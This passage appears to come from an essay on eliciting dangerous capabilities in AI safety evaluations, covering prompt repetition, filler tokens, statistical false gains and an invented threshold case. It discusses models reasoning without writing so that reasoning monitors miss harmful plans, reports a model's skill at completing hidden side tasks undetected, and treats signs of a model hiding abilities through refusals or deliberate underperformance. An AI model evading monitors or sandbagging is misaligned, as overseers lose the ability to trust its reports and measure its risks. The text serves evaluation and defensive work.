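The main objection to routine use is that repetition does very little when a model reasons first, which serious tests of dangerous capabilities usually allow. This objection holds for most tests that let the model reason. Ok and Lee found that written reasoning removed only about half of the accuracy gap caused by putting the passage after the answer options. This could support routine use, but an evaluator can close the gap by putting the passage first, without repeating anything. The objection doesn't apply to reminders in long agent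 tasks, where the goal may be far back in the prompt.

Critics can also point out that almost all of the evidence comes from harmless questions. The closest results are gains on medical exam questions and on puzzles that combine two or three facts, and evaluators can't infer from these how much scores on a test of weapons knowledge would change. Supporters can reply that the missing evidence is easy to collect. If developers ran their existing biology and hacking tests with one and two copies of each prompt for a few releases, they would soon know whether the practice is worth keeping. This reply supports a trial period better than a permanent requirement.

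A requirement to try prompt variants could also keep expanding. If two copies are mandatory, someone can ask about three copies, a different separator or a count to 300. METR's standard limits this because it requires evaluators to consider an approach only if they have reason to expect a large improvement from it. A fixed list of variants would meet that standard, as long as someone updates the list when new evidence appears.

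More comparisons will produce more false gains. Suppose a developer runs eight tests on each model release and tries three prompt variants on each test, none of which improves performance. At a two-sided significance threshold of 0.05, each comparison has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant gain, so if the 24 comparisons are independent, about 45% of releases will have at least one false gain. Requiring each gain to appear again on separate questions reduces this to about 1.5%. The risk is therefore small for an evaluator who tries a short list of variants and follows the usual rules for tuning and testing, but much larger for one who tries hundreds of prompts on a small test.

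False gains matter because they can lead to safeguards that hinder legitimate users. Anthropic writes that the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1 will keep blocking some harmless or borderline requests because it chose a wider safety margin for a more capable model.

Evaluators may also get more from spending the same hours on other methods. Written reasoning helped Opus 4.5 on competition mathematics far more than repeating the prompt did, and fine-tuning recovered much more of Llama's suppressed hazardous knowledge than prompts did. Tools can also be a bigger obstacle than wording. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams of scientists using Mythos 5.2 had significant operational problems caused by particular products and tools, not necessarily by the model's abilities.

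Some weaknesses also seem to persist when the wording changes. Both the experts and the less specialized testers who worked with Mythos 5.1 told Anthropic that it rarely produced novel ideas and kept arriving at the same design however they prompted it. Another group of testers had to use their own scientific knowledge to write prompts that elicited useful information. Prompting of that kind can make a large difference, but repeating a question doesn't add the expertise it relies on.

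A program can repeat questions overnight while people work on tools, but people still have to check the results. Under METR's protocol, someone reads every run that scored below the maximum and works out why it failed, so doubling the runs could double the reading. Evaluators could save time by reading only the cases in which the two prompts gave different results. If 13% of 500 answers changed, they would have 65 pairs to read, which might take an expert a day or two.

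These arguments support a small check more than a large program. It is worth trying two copies of the prompt on short questions, especially when the model answers immediately, and reminders on long agent tasks. The evidence doesn't justify searching through dozens of prompt styles on every test.

### Tests of what a model can do without writing

The case for routine use is much stronger when a test measures how much a model can work out before it writes anything. Some developers have people or other models read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or deception. This monitoring works best when a harmful plan is too complicated for the model to carry out without writing down its steps. If a test underestimates how much the model can do without writing, the monitors could trust the written reasoning too much.

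Plain prompts can lead evaluators to underestimate a model's capabilities. In Greenblatt's experiments, filler nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions. The test is designed to exclude written reasoning, so written reasoning can't make repetition unnecessary here.

Extra text can enter a prompt even when no user intends harm. An agent's prompt may contain thousands of tokens of files and command output after the facts the model needs, and some of those tokens might serve as filler. A model can also write its own filler, as Kimi K2.5 did when Brauer and colleagues told it to. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling the content of its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

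Overestimating what a model can do without writing out its reasoning is usually the safer mistake, since it makes a developer rely less on monitoring. But the model may be able to do more this way than its highest score from a handful of prompts shows. Pfau and colleagues' small model used filler dots well only after training with suitable examples, so a more demanding test would also train a copy of the model being tested to use filler.

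Evaluators who run these tests have to make sure the model isn't using hidden reasoning, for example by limiting the length of its replies, as Greenblatt did. They also need harder questions as models improve, since GPT-5.5 already solves nearly all of one set of arithmetic problems without filler. Adding atomic numbers is also very different from planning to sabotage a research project, so evaluators should include questions closer to the behavior the monitors are looking for.

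### A proportionate procedure

The procedure below is a proposal, not an established standard, except where a step names a source.

1. Set up the test well before trying any variants. Put the question before its answer options, and give the model written reasoning and suitable tools unless the test is meant to exclude them. METR recommends reasoning and a command line as a minimum.
2. Choose the variants before seeing any results. For short questions, compare one copy of the prompt with two. For agent tasks, compare runs with and without a reminder of the goal before each step. For tests that exclude written reasoning, add five copies and a count to 100.
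3. Try the variants on development questions, as the International Network recommends, and choose the best one.
4. Run the plain prompt and the chosen variant on the test questions. If the scores differ, check whether scoring, refusals or an answer leak explains the difference.
5. If the 95% confidence interval for the higher score includes the decision threshold, search more widely. Try worked examples, more attempts and better tools on the development questions, then test the best method on new questions.
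6. If there are signs that the model is hiding an ability, train a copy of it on a few correct demonstrations, even if the score is far below the threshold.
7. Report both the plain score and the best score, with the number of methods tried.

The list leaves out capital letters, emotional remarks and offers of tips because the evidence that they help is weak. An evaluator can still try them alongside stronger methods in the wider search.

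Step 5 builds on a rule from METR. If a developer's safety argument depends on being 95% confident that a model is below some threshold, and the confidence interval includes that threshold, the evaluator should either collect more results until the interval falls below the threshold or treat the model as above it. An evaluator who collects more results needs to correct for the repeated checks. METR also advises adjusting the score for improvements that people may find later. The proposal applies METR's rule to the higher of the two scores because a user could reach it.

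In step 6, signs of suppression could include unexplained refusals, scores well below chance, or much worse results on dangerous questions than on harmless ones of similar difficulty. Some of these can appear even in a version built to be helpful with everything. Anthropic observed that the version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dual-use or harmful biology tasks, though the company believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. One way to test that belief would be to train a copy on a few demonstrations of the affected tasks. Prompts alone would not be enough, because they were so unreliable in the auditing games. METR also suggests, but doesn't require, running the whole evaluation on a password-locked model to see whether the evaluation recovers the full score.

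### Reporting the plain and best scores

The best score can show what a determined user could get from a model, which a plain score may hide, but on its own it may not show how much searching that took. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and maximum to be the most informative figures in most cases. The mean describes typical behavior, and the maximum can show the most worrying output the model produced, which may matter more when a single dangerous answer could do harm. McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to report results under alternative conditions, such as different safeguards or different access to tools, or to state that they did no such tests. Repeating the prompt could be another condition to report.

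In one of their model texts, an imaginary developer gives its model up to three more attempts, with different wordings, on questions where the first attempt scored low. This can inflate the score, because it is close to picking the best prompt separately for each question and relies on someone who knows which answers were poor. The inflation would be smaller than on a multiple-choice test, because the example uses open-ended laboratory questions, where guessing helps much less. But a developer that uses this method should also report the score on first attempts.

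In another invented example, a model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, and reaches 68.8% in one run with slightly more academic wording. The best of ten ordinary runs would average about 60% and would reach 68.8% by chance about 4% of the time. The academic wording may therefore have helped, but the evaluator would need to run it several more times before concluding that it did.

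Some prompts may be too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving sensitive details out of the public report and giving them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, whose statement the report then includes. But a developer has little reason to treat the fact that it sent each question twice as sensitive.

### An invented threshold case

All the numbers in this case are invented. A developer will add stronger safeguards to a model unless it is 95% confident that the model scores below 60% on questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures. The 60% threshold already allows for later improvements in elicitation. The evaluator splits the 800 questions into 300 for development and 500 for testing. The model reasons in writing before it answers.

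On the development questions, the model gets 162 right with one copy of the prompt and 174 with two, so the evaluator takes both prompts to the test questions:

| Prompt | Correct answers out of 500 | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 275 | 55.0% | 50.6% to 59.4% |
| Two copies | 292 | 58.4% | 54.1% to 62.7% |

With the second copy, the model corrected 38 wrong answers and got 21 previously correct ones wrong (p ≈ 0.03). Grading the replies by meaning did not change the gain, and the model refused no questions under either prompt.

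If the evaluator had used only the plain prompt, the developer would have released the model without the stronger safeguards, because the whole interval is below 60%. The interval for two copies includes 60%, so the evaluator tries 12 other methods on the development questions. The best is to ask each question nine times and take the most common answer, which a user could do without knowing the correct answer. On 1,000 newly written questions, this method gets 640 right, or 64.0%, with an interval from 61.0% to 67.0%. This puts the model above the threshold, so the developer adds the safeguards.

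Repeating the prompt gave the evaluator a reason to look for the method that showed the model had crossed the line, although repetition alone did not show this. A critic could reply that a one-point safety margin would have prompted the same search, since the interval for the plain prompt ended at 59.4%. A margin is simpler, but it applies equally to models that gain nothing from a second copy of the prompt and models that gain a great deal. Writing 1,000 new questions costs far more than repeating 500 old ones, so it helps to know which models need new ones.

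The outcome would be less clear if none of the 12 methods had beaten two copies. Suppose the evaluator then used two copies on the 1,000 new questions and the model got 568 right. Including the first 500 questions, the total would be 860 out of 1,500, or 57.3%. The ordinary interval runs from 54.8% to 59.8%, so its upper end is just below the threshold. But this is the evaluator's second look at the data, and a standard correction for two looks multiplies the standard error by 2.18 instead of 1.96, which raises the upper end to 60.1%. Under METR's rule, the developer would have to collect more results or treat the model as above the threshold.

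Most models would not need any of this. If the model had scored 38% with one copy and 40% with two, the interval around the higher score would reach about 44%. The evaluator would report both scores and stop there, unless other evidence suggested that the model was hiding an ability.
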